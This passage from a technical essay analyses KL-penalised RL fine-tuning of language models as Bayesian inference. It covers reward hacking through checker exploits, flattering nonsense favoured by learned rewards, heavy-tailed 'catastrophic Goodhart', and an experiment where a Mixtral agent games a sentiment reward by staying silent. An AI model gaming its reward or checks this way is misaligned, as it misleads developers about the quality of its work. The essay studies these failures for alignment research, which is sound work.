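The first half of the argument has become weaker since 2022. RL without a KL penalty degraded text in the studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, but DAPO trains reasoning models without one. Such models can lose variety, but they don't generally lose coherence. One plausible defence is that short runs from a strong starting model stay near it anyway. If so, the success comes from staying close to the reference model, which many methods can do without minimising a divergence from a posterior.

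The second half of the claim depends on what counts as RL. Korbak and colleagues' main example of divergence minimisation without RL uses a forward KL, which isn't an expected reward under the policy. But DPG minimises it with policy-gradient updates, whose reward changes with the policy, as $R$ does. DPO and SMC are clearer examples because neither uses policy-gradient updates. They support the narrower claim that the posterior can be approximated without RL.

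Interaction with an environment is a more serious difficulty. Critics point out that when a model queries a search engine or talks with a person, it writes only part of the transcript, so the goal is no longer to produce the right distribution over texts. They argue that the model needs a policy, meaning a good choice in each situation. Each situation can have its own posterior, but this answer leaves open which likelihood each posterior should use.

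The order of averaging and exponentiating makes a large difference in the earlier example, where a search earns a reward of 10 one time in a hundred. The posterior over whole transcripts averages the exponentiated reward, which makes searching 99% likely. The best policy under the penalised objective exponentiates the average reward instead, which makes searching 29% likely. Yan and colleagues' method also exponentiates an average, because $Q$ estimates an average over what the environment might do.

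The methods that were interchangeable for plain text therefore give different results here. Maximising the penalised reward still gives the 29% policy, and so does minimising the reverse KL to the transcript posterior when the minimisation is restricted to policies that the model can carry out. Minimising the forward KL, or imitating transcripts that a rejection sampler has accepted, copies the posterior's choices and gives a policy that searches 99% of the time. Best-of-$n$ over transcripts can actually obtain the reward of 10 if the model can repeat the search freely, but it can't rerun a conversation with a person and keep only the version that happened to go best.

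Korbak and colleagues mention active inference and related frameworks, which treat an agent as a generative model and minimise its divergence from a distribution that represents desired behaviour. These frameworks can describe interaction, so the objection doesn't rule out divergence minimisation in general. But for models that act, the desired distribution can't simply be the reference model's transcripts reweighted by how well they turned out. Developers who fine-tune agents on their successful runs use roughly that target, and may teach the agents to favour risky actions that succeeded by luck.

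## When the reward is a poor guide

In the Bayesian interpretation, a reward that departs from what people want is a wrong likelihood, so even an exact update leads to the wrong distribution. Checkers accept some wrong answers, and reward models only approximate the preferences of the people whose choices they learned from. Korbak and colleagues add that there may be no single set of preferences to approximate, since labellers in two well-known RLHF projects agreed with one another on only 68% and 72% of comparisons. Developers often rely on the KL penalty to limit the damage, but how well it works depends on which of the reference model's outputs the errors favour.

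### A checker that accepts wrong answers

Suppose the reference model solves a problem correctly 10% of the time and produces an exploit, a wrong answer that passes the checker, 1% of the time. Both earn a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. Outputs with equal reward keep the ratio of their prior probabilities, as *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) also derives, so correct answers are ten times as likely as exploits under the exact posterior at every $\beta$.

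| $\beta$ | Correct | Exploits | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (the reference model) | 10% | 1% | 89% |
| 1 | 23% | 2.3% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 79% | 7.9% | 13% |
| Approaching 0 | 91% | 9.1% | 0% |

Exploits and correct answers both become nine times as common, so the true success rate rises from 10% to 91%. If exploits make up a growing share of the passing answers to a question, either training has not reached the posterior or the rewards are not equal.

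A small difference in reward can make exploits outnumber correct programs. Suppose the reference model produces ten correct programs for every exploit. Correct programs sometimes exceed a time limit and so earn 0.95 on average, while exploits always earn 1. At $\beta = 0.01$, this difference multiplies the odds in favour of exploits by $e^5 \approx 148$, so the posterior contains about 15 exploits for every correct program. The two are equally common at $\beta \approx 0.022$.

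Imperfect training can also favour exploits, even when they are rarer overall than correct answers. Suppose the correct answers are 100 different solutions with a probability of 0.1% each, and the exploit is a single text with a probability of 1%. Plain gradient ascent on the average reward favours individual outcomes that are already common, so here it favours the exploit. If we treat all the rejected answers as one outcome, the ratio of correct answers to exploits falls from 10 to about 6.6 when the pass rate reaches 90%, and to about 4.7 when it reaches 99%. In a real network, an exploit that works on many problems probably has a further advantage, because every success reinforces the same behaviour.

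The constant ratio holds for each question, but not for averages over questions. Suppose the exploit has a probability of 1% on every question, while the reference model solves half the questions 19.99% of the time and the other half 0.01% of the time. On average, the reference model gives ten correct answers for every exploit. In the filtered model, exploits make up 5% of the answers to the easy questions and 99% of the answers to the hard ones, so slightly more than half of all answers are exploits. A rise in the overall share of exploits is therefore not enough to conclude that training missed the posterior. A developer would also need to compare the ratios question by question.

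Some methods have no checker and reward each sampled answer for agreeing with the most common answer in its group. This reward changes with the policy, so there is no fixed likelihood and no fixed posterior. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that under the usual token-by-token KL penalty, a model can earn this reward with little penalty by changing only its final answer. This keeps the model much closer to the reference model, in KL divergence, than always writing the same reasoning would, but conditioning the whole output on the answer can keep it closer still. Suppose half of the model's lines of reasoning lead to the answer "12" with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.01. Putting "12" at the end of every line of reasoning gives a divergence of 2.3 nats, while conditioning the whole output on ending in "12" gives only 0.69. If training changes only the answers,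 it has missed the best policy even for this flawed reward.

### Errors in a graded reward

Learned rewards differ from one output to the next, so their errors can change the ratio between good and bad outputs. Write the learned reward as $r = v + x$, where $v$ is the true value of an output and $x$ is the error. The posterior's weight then splits into two factors:

$$e^{r/\beta} = e^{v/\beta}\, e^{x/\beta}$$

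If $v$ and $x$ are independent among the reference model's outputs, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of $v$. The posterior then has the same average true value as training on $v$ itself would give at the same $\beta$, and the errors only increase the divergence from the reference model. If $v$ and $x$ are also normally distributed with equal variance, the gain in true value is 71% of what a perfect reward would give at the same divergence.

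Errors in the learned reward do more harm when they are correlated with answer quality. In the next example, 90% of the reference model's answers are ordinary, with a true value and a learned reward of 0. Another 9.9% are good, with a true value and a learned reward of 1. The remaining 0.1% are flattering nonsense, with a true value of −1 and a learned reward of 2.

| $\beta$ | KL to the reference model | Average learned reward | Average true value | Share of nonsense |
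|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 3% |
| 0.35 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 4.18 | 1.56 | −0.20 | 59% |
| 0.1 | 6.86 | 2.00 | −0.99 | 99.6% |

As the penalty weakens, the true value rises, peaks near $\beta = 0.35$ and then falls below its starting point. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the regime in which raising the learned reward lowers the true one. In this example it happens even with an exact posterior, so better training would not fix it.

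### Measurements of over-optimisation

Measuring this effect requires the true reward of many outputs, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

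The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. By these formulas, the gold score is back at its starting value when the divergence is 4 times its value at the peak for best-of-$n$, and about 7.4 times for RL. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. They caution that the second can't hold near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

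Larger proxies and more data reduced the decline in gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues suggest a Bayesian explanation: a larger policy is a more accurate prior. A more accurate prior would not reduce the errors in the likelihood.

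Gao and colleagues ran most of these experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the policy earned a higher proxy score at any given divergence, but not a measurably higher gold score. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping early would. This is roughly what the Bayesian view predicts. The posterior has the highest learned reward attainable at its divergence, so a penalty that brings the policy closer to the posterior should raise the proxy score, but the argument does not imply a higher true score. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Their gold model also leaves out any gap between labels and what people want.

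The same kind of curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the RL formula to results from methods such as DPO, measuring quality by GPT-4's judgements. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit in the KL divergence. Correcting the objective for answer length didn't remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

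More recent evidence on the penalty is mixed. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with penalty coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, against a judge built from Qwen3-14B that scores answers without reasoning first. Judged by a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, which served as the gold judge, all five policies exploited the training judge to a similar degree. A much larger coefficient might have prevented this by keeping the policy close to the reference model, but it would also have prevented most of the learning.

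*GuirlVG* (2025), by contrast, found clear gains from tuning the KL coefficient when training a model to locate items on a computer screen. Multiplying the coefficient by each answer's reward, as a fraction of the maximum reward, improved results by 1.8% over the best fixed value. The reward came from rules about the predicted location, so the gains may reflect better training rather than protection against a faulty reward.

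Collecting new data addresses the cause more directly. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons in each of $k$ equal stages raises the final gold score by $b\,d \log k$. This assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same and that the distances $d$ add up across stages, but they did not test either assumption over several stages.

### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether the KL penalty can fail completely. (Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.) Their answer depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than every decaying exponential as $t$ grows.

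Suppose the reward of a random output from the reference model exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, for $t \ge 1$. Rewards above a million then have a probability of $10^{-12}$. A new policy raises this to 0.0001, keeps the reference model's proportions among these outputs, and otherwise behaves as before. The extra reward is at least about 100, because 0.0001 of the outputs earn more than a million each. (Their average is two million, so the true figure is about 200.) The divergence is tiny:

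$$0.0001 \ln \frac{0.0001}{10^{-12}} + 0.9999 \ln 0.9999 \approx 0.0017$$

With a normally distributed reward, the best policy at this divergence would gain only 0.06 standard deviations.

Raising the threshold further allows the same gain in reward with less divergence. A policy that puts probability $c/t$ on rewards above $t$ gains at least about $c$, and its divergence of roughly $(c/t)\ln(ct)$ goes to zero as $t$ grows. The penalised objective therefore has no upper limit at any $\beta$, $Z$ is infinite and no posterior exists. If the extreme rewards are all errors, such a policy is no more useful than the reference model, since it behaves identically 99.99% of the time. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They note that these policies are only one family with a high score, and that training could well find others.

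They also prove that the average true value grows without limit as $\beta$ falls to zero if the true value has no upper bound, the error is independent of it, and both have light tails. This agrees with the factorisation above. As stated, the theorem also covers exponential tails, but $Z$ is then infinite once $\beta$ is small enough, so the tails must be lighter than every exponential.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption, and assuming only that the error averages zero at every true value isn't enough to replace it. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true value has a standard normal distribution, and the reward contains noise only for outputs whose true value is between −1 and 1. Selecting for very high rewards then selects almost entirely for noise. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true value tends to 0. It does stay bounded, but it tends to 1, because among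 the noisy outputs a higher true value still makes a very high reward more likely.

To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Llama texts are the more relevant test because a chat model is a realistic reference model. The rewards for these texts looked approximately normal, as did the Pythia-based model's rewards for random tokens. Starling's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous but compatible with a light tail.

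Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so the paper also reports a search for token sequences with high Starling rewards. The best one scored about 1.9 above the chat model's average, but its log-probability under that model was about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model and gain only 0.019 in reward. (The paper prints 0.026, which doesn't match its inputs.) This is strong evidence that the sequences found can't raise the reward much without a large KL divergence, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible texts.

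The failure did occur when a 1-billion-parameter model was trained with PPO on a reward that included an artificial heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. The code adjusted the penalty to steer the divergence towards a chosen value, yet the reward exceeded a billion and the model filled its texts with "the". The theorem's policies write extreme outputs only rarely, so the run is better evidence of the general danger than of the exact mechanism.

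A limit on output length rules out a heavy tail and guarantees that the posterior exists, but a few outputs with absurdly high rewards can still dominate it. Limiting the reward to a fixed range avoids this, and automatic checkers that return 0 or 1 already do so. Limiting the reward can be a mistake, though, if the true value has a heavy tail, as with a trading system's profits.

### When the reference model is only an imitation

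A faulty reward does less harm if the prior gives almost no probability to bad behaviour. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that developers can't count on this when the reference model merely imitates people they trust.

Training an imitator reduces $\mathrm{KL}(\text{people} \,\|\, \pi_0)$. If people never take some action and the imitator takes it 1% of the time, this divergence is only 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has no KL penalty, but its divergence from the people, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \text{people})$, is infinite. A small penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy stays close to what people would do.

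Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which averages the predictions of many hypotheses about how people act. One hypothesis might be that people behave normally until some event that has never happened, and from then on do whatever maximises the reward. Past data can't favour an ordinary hypothesis over this one, because both made the same predictions. If this hypothesis has weight $w$ in the average, the imitator gives any course of action at least $w$ times the probability that the hypothesis does. A policy that follows the hypothesis therefore has a KL divergence of at most $-\ln w$ from the imitator, however long it runs.

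The imitator's prior halves the weight of a hypothesis for every extra bit in the shortest program that expresses it. If it takes 30 extra bits to describe the event and the new behaviour, the divergence is at most about 21 nats. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is then at most about 2.1, while the extra reward can keep accumulating for as long as the agent acts. More training data helps very little, because the number of simple events that have never happened shrinks extremely slowly.

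The theorem relies on strong assumptions. It concerns an imitator that no computer can run, because the imitator considers every computable hypothesis. It also assumes that the reward is easy to describe and that a simple unprecedented event occurs. The theorem shows only that a high-reward policy exists within a small divergence of the imitator. For this to be dangerous, the agent must be able to find that policy, and very high rewards must require bad behaviour. Cohen and colleagues think this is plausible for agents able to interfere with their own reward, though today's systems are too weak to test it.

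One experiment tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a conversation of 256 tokens, with plain Mixtral as both the student and the reference model. The reward was a score from 0 to 1 for how positive the sentiment of each student reply was. A special network architecture guaranteed that the agent's divergence from the reference model stayed within 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

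With 20 nats of divergence, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Most of the agent's divergence came at the start, while it established the pattern. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added little divergence. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5 preferred the plain model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons, and to the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

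Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 ($e^{10}$) real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, though they didn't check this against Mixtral's training data. If they are right, the agent is within 10 nats of the model but more than 10 nats from the people the model imitates. The experiment does show convincingly that a total divergence that sounds small can allow a lasting change in behaviour, and that this change can be easy to miss in the average divergence per token.

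One proposed remedy is a more cautious reference model. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it. These probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. If the true description of the trusted people is among the plausible hypotheses, a policy diverges from them no more than it diverges from this reference model, so a limit on the penalty limits both. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

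### Chi-squared penalties

Another remedy is to keep the reference model and penalise large increases in probability more heavily. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use the chi-squared divergence:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_y \pi_0(y) \left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - 1\right)^2$$

It grows with the probability ratio itself, whereas the KL divergence grows with the ratio's logarithm. With $\beta D_{\chi^2}$ as the only penalty, setting the derivative to zero gives

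$$\pi(y) = \pi_0(y)\left(1 + \frac{r(y) - m}{\beta}\right)$$

where $m$ is the reference model's average reward. (If this makes some probabilities negative, they become zero and $m$ has to be adjusted.) The weight now rises linearly with the reward, not exponentially. For the three greetings at $\beta = 1$, the result is 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25, compared with 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 under the KL penalty.

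The chi-squared divergence limits how much training can magnify errors in the reward. If the error has a root-mean-square size $\epsilon$ on the reference model's outputs, its average on the policy's outputs is at most $\epsilon\sqrt{1 + 2D_{\chi^2}}$. The KL divergence gives no such bound. In the heavy-tailed example, the new policy has a KL divergence of 0.0017 but a chi-squared divergence of about 5,000, and moving the threshold further out doesn't reduce the chi-squared divergence. With a tail of $1/t^3$, the reward's variance is finite and the chi-squared objective has a best policy, while the KL objective still has none. With a tail of $1/t^2$, even the chi-squared objective is unbounded.

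Huang and colleagues' algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing the log ratio with the sum of the ratio and its logarithm. This corresponds to using a chi-squared penalty together with a KL penalty. For rewards between 0 and $R$, the best policy can raise an output's probability by at most a factor of roughly $1 + R/\beta$, compared with up to $e^{R/\beta}$ for the KL penalty alone. At $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

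The paper illustrates the difference between the KL penalty and the combined penalty with four possible answers. A safe answer has a reference probability of 50% and a true reward of 0.5. Two rare answers have a probability of $1/(2n)$ each, where $n$ is the number of comparisons in the data. One is excellent, with a reward of 1, and the other is worthless, with a reward of 0. The fourth answer has the remaining probability and is also worthless. With $n = 100$, there is a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, and their learned rewards may then be swapped. At $\beta = 0.1$, the KL posterior for this mistaken reward gives the worthless rare answer 60% and the safe answer 40%. With the combined penalty, the worthless rare answer gets about 3% and the safe one 93%.

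The comparison is less one-sided if $\beta$ can differ between the methods. At $\beta \approx 0.22$, the KL posterior gives the safe answer 83% probability. Setting $\beta = 1/\ln n$ keeps the posterior's reward less than $1/\sqrt{n}$ below the safe answer's, and that gap shrinks at the same rate as Huang and colleagues' bound for χPO. This example therefore doesn't show that every $\beta$ fails, and they use a more elaborate one to support that claim.

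They prove that χPO does nearly as well as any policy whose outputs the data cover adequately. The proof assumes that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the network can represent the best policy, and that the implied rewards are bounded. The error bound contains a factor of $e^{2R}$, which they describe as unavoidable under the Bradley–Terry model.

The chi-squared penalty also limits how much training can amplify rare successes. If the reference model solves a problem once in a million attempts and $\beta = 0.001$, the best policy under this penalty multiplies that success rate by about 1,000, which raises it to only 0.1%, while the exact KL posterior would almost always succeed. The penalty doesn't help with the faulty checker either. The best policy scales the reference probability of each answer by a factor that depends only on the reward, so the ratio of correct answers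 to exploits stays at 10 to 1 here too.

### The case for the KL penalty

The standard justification for the penalty, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also gives, is that it keeps the policy near the texts on which the reward model was trained. The penalty does provide this protection when rewards are bounded and $\beta$ is moderate. For example, with rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of a disastrous answer with a prior probability of $10^{-12}$ stays below one in 40 million. At $\beta = 0.001$, the same calculation gives no useful limit.

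Other divergences can be much worse. Cohen and colleagues show that if developers limit the total variation distance instead of the KL divergence, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest expected reward. When the reward is faulty, these may be the wrong actions, even if the reference model imitates people perfectly. An action that the reference model never takes can also become likely, whereas any finite limit on the KL divergence would keep its probability at zero.

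But the KL penalty depends only on how probable outputs are, so it can discourage a rare insight as much as a rare exploit. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge", because it limits how far the policy can follow a bad reward but doesn't correct it. This seems right, and it's a reason to put more effort into improving the reward, but not to drop the penalty while the reward is unreliable.

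If developers can recognise the bad outputs, they can remove them from the posterior with little loss of penalised reward. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that with a KL penalty, making bad outputs rarer lowers the penalised reward of a policy near its optimum. By the formula for missing modes, removing outputs that make up 1% of the posterior lowers it by only 0.001 at $\beta = 0.1$. The hard part is finding outputs that the reward scores highly and people would reject.
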